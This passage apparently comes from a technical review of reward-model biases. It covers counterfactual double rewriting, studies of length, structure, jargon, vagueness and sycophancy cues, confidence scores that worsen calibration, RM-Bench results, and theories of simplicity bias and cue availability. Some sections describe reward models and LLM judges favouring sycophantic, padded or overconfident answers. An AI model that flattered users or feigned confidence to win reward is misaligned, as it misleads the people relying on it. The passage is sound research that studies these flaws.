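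To cancel such side effects, they rewrite each answer twice. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the result of rewriting answer $y$ so that it has the feature ($w = 1$) or lacks it ($w = 0$). For an answer that starts with the feature, the effect is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

If an answer has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. If the answer starts without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The comparison uses only the two rewrites, so both versions have been through the rewriter.

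Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelt review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, this double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the other estimates drifted away from zero.

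On several leading reward models, the simpler procedure of subtracting the average reward of short answers from that of long ones gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than the double rewrites did. The paper concludes that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

That conclusion applies most directly to averages taken across different prompts. Each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary shift, and if the shift happens to be higher for prompts that draw long answers, length will appear to raise the reward. The correlations within sets of eight avoid this problem because all eight answers share a prompt. But longer answers within a set may still say more, so some of the 0.72 correlation on WebGPT is probably a response to content.

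Double rewriting has its own limits, especially when the feature under test is length. Its proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the feature. But a rewriter tends to add material when told to lengthen an answer and cut material when told to shorten it. These changes depend on the direction and don't cancel, so the estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of the material added or cut. The size of an effect also doesn't show whether it is excessive, which can only be judged by asking people about the same pairs.

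### Five cues, one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with human judges on five cues: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). The researchers used double rewriting to make counterfactual pairs. For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models had all been trained on the same public collection of preference data, Skywork, so the researchers could also look for each cue in a sample of 2,500 training pairs.

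| Cue | Reward models prefer the version with more of it | Human raters prefer that version | Training labels, where only one answer has the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 65.5% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | not given |
| Vagueness | about 61% | less often | not given |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 54.4% |
| Sycophancy | less often than humans | about 50% | not given |

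The reward models' strongest preference was for structured answers, which is also the preference with the least evidence of a fault. They chose the structured answer about as often as human raters given the same counterfactual pairs, although this was 24 points more often than in the training labels.

The two rates differ because they come from different kinds of pair. In a training pair, the answers also differ in accuracy, detail and much else, and these differences often outweigh the layout. In a counterfactual pair, little else differs, so even a slight preference for lists determines which answer scores higher. A label share of 65.5% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. If a reward model added exactly that much for structure and the two answers were otherwise equal, it would pick the structured one every time. A rate of 89.5% could therefore occur even if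 the reward model favoured structure no more than the labels do.

The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for turning structured answers back into plain ones is the sycophancy prompt, which is for removing agreeable language. This is probably a misprint, but if they used that prompt, the pairs behind their structure result may not have isolated structure.

For jargon, the conclusion changes in the opposite direction. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version more than twice as often as the raters did, but less often than the training labels favoured jargon. The raters may have been a poor match for the rewrites, because GPT-4o had been told to write for "a technically proficient audience" and the raters were ordinary online workers. Even so, the reward models and the raters disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs, while unrelated choices with the same overall rates would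 disagree on about 49%. The reward models seem to have been unable to predict which pieces of jargon people would mind.

Length is the clearest case of excess among the five. Most raters rejected the longer version, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1% of pairs. The human figure is based on the 89 pairs left after ties and split votes, so its margin of error is about ten points, far less than the 26-point gap between raters and models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that length correlated with the human labels about as much in the training sample as in the new pairs, which suggests that the training labels contributed little to the models' preference for this kind of length. The rewriting prompt asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed, so much of the extra length was presumably padding. The result shows that these models reward padding, but it isn't evidence against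 rewarding an answer for covering more material.

The vagueness result is harder to interpret. Three of the researchers did the rating because the questions required expertise, and they knew what the study was about. The vague answers may also have had an advantage in layout. In the printed example, the vague version lists its points under short labels, while the specific version is running prose. Reward models that favour structured answers nine times out of ten might favour the vague version because of its layout.

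The reward models favoured agreement with the user slightly less than people did. Language models prompted to judge the pairs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who used such judges to label training pairs could introduce a preference for flattery that human labellers didn't have.

Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between the cue and the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of human ones, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs matter more because they show that, on average, people mildly disliked the cues the reward models favoured. Disagreement between raters would shrink the human correlation towards zero, but it wouldn't turn a positive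 one negative. The average is a poor guide to any single cue because it combines structure, which people liked, with jargon and padding, which they didn't. Further training on counterfactual pairs reduced the excess for length, jargon and vagueness.

### Stated confidence

Tone is harder to isolate than length, because changing "I think" to "without any doubt" may also change what an answer claims. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by leaving the answers unchanged and appending a random confidence score out of ten, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). They used answer pairs from RewardBench and put an instruction before each prompt that asked for such a score.

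In two tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer, one stating high confidence and the other low. One test used the better answer from each RewardBench pair and the other used the worse one. Both ArmoRM (a reward model built on Llama 3) and a model trained by direct preference optimisation consistently preferred the high-confidence copy. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities can then be used to score answers. In a third test, the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence, and the models picked the worse answer much more often than when neither answer stated its confidence.

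Since the copies were identical apart from the number, nothing else in the answer can explain the preference. Whether the preference is excessive again depends on the benchmark. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong should prefer the copy that admits to doubt, but a judge who can't tell may reasonably take confidence as a sign of correctness if confident answers have usually been right. In the planets example, an astronomer would mark down "Mercury. Confidence: 9", while someone with no idea might trust it a little more than "Mercury. Confidence: 2". Both models usually ranked the better answer above the worse one when no scores were attached, so they had some ability to judge the answers, but a model can rank two answers correctly without being able to identify the second as wrong.

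Preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so the reward models' preference for "9" over "2" can't be compared with the labelers'. The reward models must have learned this preference from something else, perhaps from pretraining or from labelers who favoured assertive wording, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

The preference can affect a policy once its answers include such scores. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B twice with the same reward model, once on ordinary prompts and once with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When the model answered directly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the error was 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.55 after training with confidence scores. For Mistral-7B,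 which had its own reward model, the error hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

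## Simplicity as short description and as insensitivity to small edits

Researchers usually explain reward models' excess reliance on length by saying that length is a simpler cue than quality. "Simple" has at least two precise meanings here. A rule may have a short description, or small edits to the input may rarely change its output. Some cues rank differently under the two meanings, and most of the evidence for either comes from images, bit strings and text classification, not from reward models.

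### The argument from short rules

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, extend the idea from strings to cues:

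$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{f:\ \mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f).$$

Here $p_{Y|X}$ is the labelling that follows from the cue, $f$ is any rule that turns inputs into labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the rule's error on the training set, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The complexity of length is then the size of the shortest program that picks the longer answer with almost no mistakes. The argument that length beats quality runs as follows:

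1. A program that counts words is short.
2. A program that judges quality is long.
3. Training favours the shorter of two rules that fit the labels.
4. A reward model therefore learns to count words.

Comparing two responses by word count takes only a short program. In Python, `len(a.split()) > len(b.split())` does it in 31 characters. It is plausible that judging quality takes a long program, since developers train reward models precisely because they can't write such a program, but that reasoning doesn't measure the program's length. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) points out that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task, is uncomputable. Finding a short program sets an upper limit on the complexity, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist.

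The coloured-shapes experiment, in which networks preferred colour to every other cue, gives some experimental support to the claim that training favours short rules. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, Scimeca and colleagues estimated a cue's complexity in that study by looking for the smallest network that could memorise labels that followed the cue. This is sensible, but it counts network parameters rather than characters of Python, so it already measures how simple a cue is for a network.

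The claim also concerns rules that fit the labels. On WebGPT, the length heuristic disagrees with 44.3% of them. To compare an inaccurate short rule with a more accurate long one, statisticians use the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of the rule to the number of bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known. Without a rule, each label costs one bit. With a rule that is right with probability $p$, it costs

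$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

so a rule saves $N(1-H(p))$ bits over $N$ labels. The table applies this to the accuracies that Singhal and colleagues reported.

| Dataset | Pairs | Saved by the length heuristic | Saved by the reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 184 bits | 755 bits | 571 bits |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 2,004 bits | 11,123 bits | 9,119 bits |
| Stack | 100,000 | 2,676 bits | 11,871 bits | 9,195 bits |

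At eight bits per character, a preference for short programs would favour a better rule for WebGPT over the word counter only if the rule's program is at most 71 characters longer. For RLCD and Stack the limit is about 1,150 characters. It is hard to imagine a Python program of that size that judges answers from raw text as well as these reward models did. If training favoured short Python programs, all three reward models should have ended up counting words or applying some other crude rule, but all three predicted the labels better than the length heuristic does. The argument accounts for the reliance on length but would rule out everything else that reward models learn.

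### The choice of language

The obvious repair is to measure rules in a different language. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$,

$$K_A(s) \le K_B(s) + c_{AB},$$

where $c_{AB}$ is the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. Since the constant doesn't depend on $s$, it hardly matters for very long strings.

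The choice of language matters greatly for reward models. Suppose that language $B$ is Python plus a copy of Llama-7B, so that a program can use the network's internal features without including its parameters. A program in Python alone would first have to write out all seven billion parameters, which take 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. An allowance of 571 bits is negligible next to a constant of that size, so the theorem cannot show which rule is simpler.

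A judgement of quality may be quite short in the richer language. Llama-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Picking out one of them takes 12 bits, and a rough weight for it might take six more, so 571 bits would be enough for a weighted sum of about 31 features. A rule that is far too long in Python could therefore fit within 571 bits here. Experiments would have to show whether 31 features are enough to raise accuracy on WebGPT from 55.7% to 61.5%. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so a reward model isn't limited to the ones it starts with.

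Two hard cases suggest that this kind of change of language is necessary. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer had an even number of characters and the rejected one an odd number. The rule `len(a) % 2 == 0` takes 15 characters, about half as many as the word counter, and would fit the labels perfectly. By the argument from short rules, a reward model should learn this rule before it learns length, yet nobody expects it to find the rule easily.

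The rule is difficult for a language model to apply because the model processes tokens, not characters. It would have to determine whether each token has an odd or even number of characters and then combine the results. Let $x_i$ be −1 if token $i$ has an odd number of characters and +1 otherwise. The total number of characters is even exactly when the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ is +1. Theorists call this product PARITY and have studied it closely.

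Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that PARITY can be stated simply in several formal languages that theorists use to describe transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. One of these is RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate a transformer's layers. Other researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes PARITY. But training transformers to do it is difficult, and those that learn it on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state, learn it easily. The rule is equally short for both kinds of network, so its length can't explain the difference.

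A defender of description length could look for a language in which PARITY has a long description. RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, may not be able to express PARITY at all, although Hahn and Rofin caution that nobody understands the limits of RASP-L well. But the explanation then depends entirely on the choice of language. If researchers choose the language by checking which rules are hard for transformers, description length in that language only restates what they observed.

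Agreement with the user, by contrast, would take a long Python program to detect from raw text. The program would have to find the user's claim, find what the answer asserts about it, and recognise a match however it was paraphrased. A learner that favoured short Python programs would neglect this cue. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. The tendency varies, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did not favour agreement excessively, but any model that shows it must have some way of detecting agreement.

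The ranking of cues changes a great deal with the language:

| Cue | Python, from raw text | A pretrained network's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is longer | very short | short |
| Even number of characters | very short | probably long |
| Agreement with the user | very long | short, if a feature already tracks it |
| Correctness on a familiar fact | very long | short, if the network has learned the fact |
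| Correctness on a new sum | short | probably long |

The last two rows use the same word for very different tasks. Python adds large numbers with a single symbol, while a language model that has learned many facts can still make mistakes when it adds.

These entries come from reasoning rather than measurement, though researchers can check some of them by training small classifiers to read a cue from the network's internal states. Experiments have established only that image classifiers rely on colour over other cues when all of them predict the label equally well, that transformers struggle with PARITY while recurrent networks don't, and that reward models learn more than word counts. It is still an inference that computing quality takes a long program, that pretraining shortens that program, and that the shortening decides which cue a reward model uses.

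### Rules that small edits rarely change

Sensitivity gives a more direct reason why PARITY is hard. Let $f$ be a rule that assigns +1 or −1 to every string $x$ of $n$ bits, and let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the same string with bit $i$ flipped. The sensitivity of $f$ at $x$ is the number of bits whose flip changes the output, and average sensitivity is the mean over all strings:

$$s(f,x) = \#\{i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\}, \qquad \text{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(f,x).$$

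For three-bit strings, flipping any bit changes PARITY, so its average sensitivity is 3. FIRST, which copies the first bit, has an average sensitivity of 1. MAJORITY outputs the more common value. At 111 and 000, no single flip changes it. At each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two bits in the majority changes it, so its average sensitivity is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. For longer strings, PARITY's average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, MAJORITY's grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and FIRST's stays at 1. FIRST is what *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) calls a sparse function, which depends on only a few of its inputs.

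Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive rule on long inputs must be fragile. When its parameters change by a tiny random amount, the expected squared change in its output is at least about $\text{as}(f)/n$ in the limit of long inputs. For PARITY this bound is 1, the same error as outputting 0 for every string when the right outputs are +1 and −1. For MAJORITY and FIRST it goes to zero. Parameter settings that compute PARITY therefore lie in very narrow minima of the training loss, where gradient descent is unlikely to land.

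Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each rule and length. The loss minima became steadily sharper with length for PARITY and stayed orders of magnitude flatter for the other rules. In another experiment, they took random rules on ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The rules the transformers learned, measured over all 1,024 strings, had lower average sensitivity than the true rules, and the difference was greater with fewer training examples. Preference data leave a far larger share of possible inputs unlabelled, although that experiment had no noisy labels and no pretrained network.

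*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers whether low-sensitivity rules are simply more numerous and concludes that the bias towards them is real. A short argument supports this. If you multiply any rule by PARITY, the flips that used to change its output no longer do, and vice versa. Each rule with sensitivity $s$ is thus paired with one of sensitivity $n-s$, so neither end of the scale has more rules than the other.

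The theory has limits. Hahn and Rofin describe the shape of the loss but not the path training takes through it. Their theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers that read a whole text at once, whereas most reward models start from language models in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. A result about infinitely long inputs can also be misleading for inputs of ordinary length. The 2026 paper proves that, on long enough inputs, a transformer must have some strings at which no single bit flip matters. FIRST has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes it. The theory therefore predicts that transformers effectively can't learn FIRST, but they learn it easily at practical lengths.

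The difficulty also depends on whether the model can write out intermediate results. When Hahn and Rofin let a transformer write down the parity of each successive stretch of the string, every step depended on only two values, and the pits stayed shallow even at a length of around 300. A reward model that writes a critique before scoring could in principle count this way, but one that returns only a single number can't write out the steps.

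### Length, tone and correctness under small edits

Sensitivity can be applied to answer pairs by using words or digits in place of bits. Suppose a user asks for 4,318 + 2,957, and one answer is 7,275 and the other is 7,285. The first is correct, but changing one digit of the question, to make it 4,318 + 2,967, would make the second correct instead.

Swapping one word for another in the Jupiter or the Mercury answer changes neither word count, so it can't change which answer is longer. The same is true for every pair, so the length cue has zero sensitivity to replacement.

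Confident tone lies in between. Changing "Jupiter, I think" to "Jupiter, I know" removes the answer's only hedge, and adding "perhaps" to a short, flat assertion makes it tentative. If the Mercury answer sounds assured in every bullet point, its tone is harder to change, because softening one point leaves the rest assured. Hahn and colleagues describe low-sensitivity functions in general as those where many separate parts of the input carry the same information, so changing one part rarely matters. This is usually true of formatting too, since an answer with five bullet points still looks like a list after losing one.

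Sensitivity predicts that length is the easiest cue, followed by formatting, confident tone, correctness and finally the even character count. Last place for the even character count matches intuition, and description length in Python could not put it there. Researchers who edit answers already allow for the fragility of correctness. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of training answers that were meant to keep their meaning. They required at least 85% of the tokens in a maths answer to overlap with the original, compared with 55% in ordinary conversation, and required every number to be kept.

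This prediction is less secure than it looks, because length has zero sensitivity partly as a result of allowing only edits that replace words. Such edits also never change whether an answer has an even number of words, which is not an easy cue. If words can also be inserted or deleted, each single-word edit of this kind changes whether the count is even, but it can affect which answer is longer only if the two word counts are equal or differ by one. The length cue then has low sensitivity when the gap in length is wide and higher sensitivity when it is narrow.

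Correctness may also be less sensitive than the sum suggests. In the Jupiter answer, replacing "Jupiter", "ten" or "hours" can make the answer wrong, but replacing most of the other words can't. A rule that depends on three words out of ten is more like FIRST than PARITY, and transformers learn sparse rules well. Long calculations, where an error in any digit spoils the result, are closer to PARITY. Sensitivity is therefore a reason to expect trouble with arithmetic and code, but a much weaker reason to expect it with factual questions.

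Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, make a related criticism of average sensitivity. They fed texts of 256 tokens to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B and measured how much each token influenced the output. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, which means that this handful accounted for at least half of it. A total or average over tokens hides such concentration. They propose noise stability instead, which disturbs all the inputs at once:

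$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = E[f(X)f(Y)], \qquad Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal vectors and $\rho$ sets how closely the disturbed input $Y$ follows the original $X$. With $\rho = 0.9$, a rule that returns its first input has a stability of 0.9. The product of 25 inputs has a stability of $0.9^{25}$, or 0.07. The new measure suits real-valued networks better, but PARITY remains at the bottom.

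Pretraining raises the most serious doubt about applying any of this to reward models. Hahn and colleagues extended sensitivity to natural text by having a language model propose plausible replacements for groups of words and measuring how much the correct label varied. They then compared 15 language tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one sentence implies another. The more sensitive the task, the less a model that simply averages word representations improved on always guessing the most common label, with a correlation of −0.71. The correlation was −0.82 for a recurrent network without pretrained contextual representations, but −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer.

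They suggest that pretraining turns text into representations from which a low-sensitivity rule can predict the label. One wrong word in an answer may then change many internal features, and a rule that uses those features no longer depends on a single input. Sensitivity thus depends on what counts as the input, much as description length depends on the language used for the description. RoBERTa still made more mistakes on the more sensitive examples within a set of film reviews. But the study measured how hard each task was on its own, and a reward model that could learn either of two cues might still learn the less sensitive one.

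The sensitivity explanation has the same weakness when applied to agreement with the user. Changing "you're right" to "you're wrong" reverses agreement, and so can changing one word of the user's claim. Measured on raw text, agreement is about as sensitive to small edits as factual correctness, so sensitivity gives no reason to expect reward models to favour agreement over truth.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs subtle errors with differences in style, is the nearest existing test on reward models. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The wrong answer differs from the correct one only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the error lowered the score by 0.01. A longer version kept the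 error and added a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, which raised the score by 0.19 to 4.66.

For conversational questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert factual errors into it, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right answer and one wrong one. For safety, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with one that only sounds harmful, and the worse answer does the opposite.

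GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a concise summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right, detailed with markdown | easy | easy | normal |

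In the easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones, both answers have the same style, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The score for each split is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the right answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, on HelpSteer3 preference data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table lists their 2026 scores alongside two from the original benchmark paper.

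| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (2026) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (2026) | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, because each contains the same errors. If it also couldn't detect the errors, it would score 50% on each. Qwen3-4B scores 74.4% when the styles match, so it detects many of the errors, yet it scores below 50% when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On a test of this size, failing to recognise the right answer can't explain a score below chance. Something must be making the model favour wrong answers, and style is what the researchers varied.

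A simple model can estimate how much style affects the scores. Suppose that the margin between right and wrong answers of the same style is normally distributed with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1, and that an elaborate style adds a fixed bonus $b$. The scores on the easy, normal and hard splits are then $\Phi(\mu+b)$, $\Phi(\mu)$ and $\Phi(\mu-b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen3-4B, the normal score gives $\mu = 0.66$, and half the gap between the easy and hard splits gives $b = 0.79$, so the style bonus is larger than the average margin between right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, $\mu = 0.73$ and $b = 0.65$, so correctness has slightly more effect than style. Model size may not explain the difference, since the larger model also had a longer maximum input and more adjustable parameters during fine-tuning.

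The pattern isn't universal. SOLAR, a chat model, did best when the right answer was the plainer one. This may reflect how the benchmark scores chat models more than anything SOLAR learned about quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues normally compare the probability a chat model assigns to an answer with the probability assigned by the model it was trained from. When that earlier model is unavailable, they use only the logarithm of the chat model's probability, which falls with every added token. If they scored SOLAR this way, its preference for short answers would follow largely from the formula.

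Even a hard score of 41.3% doesn't measure excess reliance. The concise answers are summaries, so they leave out content. In conversation they average 40 tokens, against roughly 350 to 490 for the detailed versions, and a person might reasonably prefer a full answer with one error to a single sentence with none. The labels in HelpSteer3 may favour detail for that reason. If so, even the best predictor of those labels would lose accuracy on the hard split when it was unsure which answer contained the error.

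The score also cannot show why the reward model relies on style, because several explanations predict the same result. A preference for functions that are insensitive to small edits predicts it, because small edits barely change length or markdown, while a one-word edit can add or remove some of the errors. A preference for short descriptions predicts it too, since a few lines of code can count words and bullet points. The model would also rely on style if style were easier to read from the pretrained network, lowered the loss earlier in training, or predicted the training labels better than correctness did.

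The scores by subject are only weak evidence. Averaged over the three splits, Qwen3-4B scored 80.5% on safety, 67.3% on maths, 65.5% on conversation and 62.6% on code. Signs of refusal tend to appear throughout an answer, so sensitivity would predict the high safety score, but refusals are also familiar and easy to recognise by other standards. If tiny errors were the main obstacle, conversation should be harder than maths, because its errors are inserted into an otherwise correct answer, while the maths answers are separate attempts that may differ in many places. Conversation did score lower than maths, but by less than two points.

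To separate sensitivity from description length, an experimenter would need two cues that these notions rank in opposite orders. The cues could be whether an answer has an even number of characters and which answer contains more words from an arbitrary list of 500. The list makes the second rule long to describe in any language, but replacing one word seldom changes which answer has more listed words, just as flipping one bit seldom changes MAJORITY. If both cues predicted every training label, a reward model biased towards short descriptions would learn the even-count rule, while one biased towards insensitivity to edits would learn the list rule. Learning the list rule would be evidence against description length but not against availability, since a network can probably recognise individual words more easily than it can count characters.

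## Availability: how easily a pretrained network can read a cue

Availability is how easily a given network can extract a cue from its input and use it, regardless of how well the cue predicts the label. The same cue can be more available to one network than another, just as PARITY is easy for recurrent networks but hard for transformers. In a reward model, availability depends largely on pretraining.

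Availability may explain why reward models rely too much on length, but researchers have to measure or change it separately from what the network ends up doing. If they infer that length was available just from seeing a reward model rely on it, they haven't explained the reliance.

### A more available cue can beat a better one

Hermann and colleagues changed it directly. They made artificial datasets with two cues, the core and the shortcut, and hid both in a list of 100 numbers. Each cue had its own random direction in the 100-dimensional space, $w_c$ or $w_s$, and the input was

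$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $z$ is the value of a cue and $\alpha$ is its amplification. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how often it gives the right label. The description length hardly changes either, since each rule takes the sign of a weighted sum of the same 100 numbers. If amplification changes what a network learns, neither predictivity nor description length can be the reason.

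The core cue gave the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more amplified, eight-layer networks favoured it, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its scale in the input was 64 times that of the core cue. The best classifier for those data gives the core value about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut value, but the trained networks relied on the shortcut more than that classifier does. This excess reliance grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, and it was larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in purely linear ones.

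They also varied nesting, the number of layers of a random network that a cue passes through before being added to the input. The trained network has to undo those layers to recover the cue. Networks favoured the less deeply nested cue, but this is weaker evidence that availability is a separate notion, because nesting also makes the rule longer to write down.

A linear network should not care about amplification. If a cue arrives 64 times larger, a weight 64 times smaller gives exactly the same predictions, so the best linear rule is unaffected. Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, which behave like kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples. In the linear case, the network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their amplification. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero,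 it is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c,$$

where $\mu$ is the average size of a cue's value in the direction of the correct label. It fixes the predictivity through $\rho = \Phi(\mu)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In the planets example, labelers chose the correct answer in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 60%, which gives $\mu = 0.84$ for correctness and 0.25 for length. Length would need about 3.3 times the amplification of correctness before such a network became more sensitive to it.

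That figure is only an illustration. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel and assumes little variation within each class. The difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but the experiments are better evidence that it can be large.

Hermann and colleagues found similar results with images. They coloured a circle and a square according to the two cues and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. When the circle covered four times as much of the image as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Bullet points and an assured tone may be the equivalent in text, since they often run through a whole answer. This repetition also makes them insensitive to small edits, so sensitivity and availability will often favour the same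 cue.

Their test closest to a reward model used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They froze it and trained only a new linear output layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model's reliance on the background still varied with how much of it was visible and how noisy it was. A model with a linear output layer can therefore still have the bias, because the nonlinear layers beneath determine how strongly each cue reaches the output layer. Most reward models also have a linear output layer, although developers usually train the layers beneath it as well.

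### Measuring availability before reward training

Availability in language models is usually measured as extractability. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a fine-tuned model would use a weak cue when a simple classifier could read a better one from its internal representations. They proposed that the model's choice can be predicted from how extractable each cue is after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for telling the cues apart. According to the summary of their result in *MultiContrievers* (2024), models judging whether a sentence is grammatical relied on spurious cues that were very extractable.

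The measurement uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read one cue from the network's internal state. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because a probe can memorise its training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the cue's labels to someone who has the internal states. One way to compute this is to reveal the labels in blocks and retrain the probe after each block:

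$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i \ge 1}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i+1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Here $n_1$ is the size of the first block, whose labels take one bit each, $h_j$ is the internal state for example $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. If the probe needs only the first 50 to learn to read length and then makes almost no mistakes, the total is little more than 50 bits. If it never does better than 70% on correctness, the total is close to 900 bits. This total is again a description length, but in terms of the network's own features and measured by experiment.

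*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to GPT-2 policies. It measures the spurious cue by comparing texts that contain only that cue with texts that contain neither. It measures the target cue by keeping the spurious cue in every text and varying the target. Across its sentiment tasks, the spurious cue took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the target. This ratio matters more than either number alone because the cues compete.

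A developer could do the same with a language model before turning it into a reward model. A linear reward head gives a margin of $w \cdot (h_a - h_b)$ between answers $a$ and $b$, where $w$ is the head's weight vector, so the probe should read the difference between the two internal states. Counterfactual pairs would supply the examples:

| Cue | The two versions of an answer | What should stay the same |
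|---|---|---|
| Length | brief, and padded | facts, layout, hedging |
| Tone | "I think it is Jupiter", and "I know it is Jupiter" | the claim, number of words |
| Formatting | paragraph, and bullet points | wording |
| Correctness | right, and with an inserted error | length, tone, layout |

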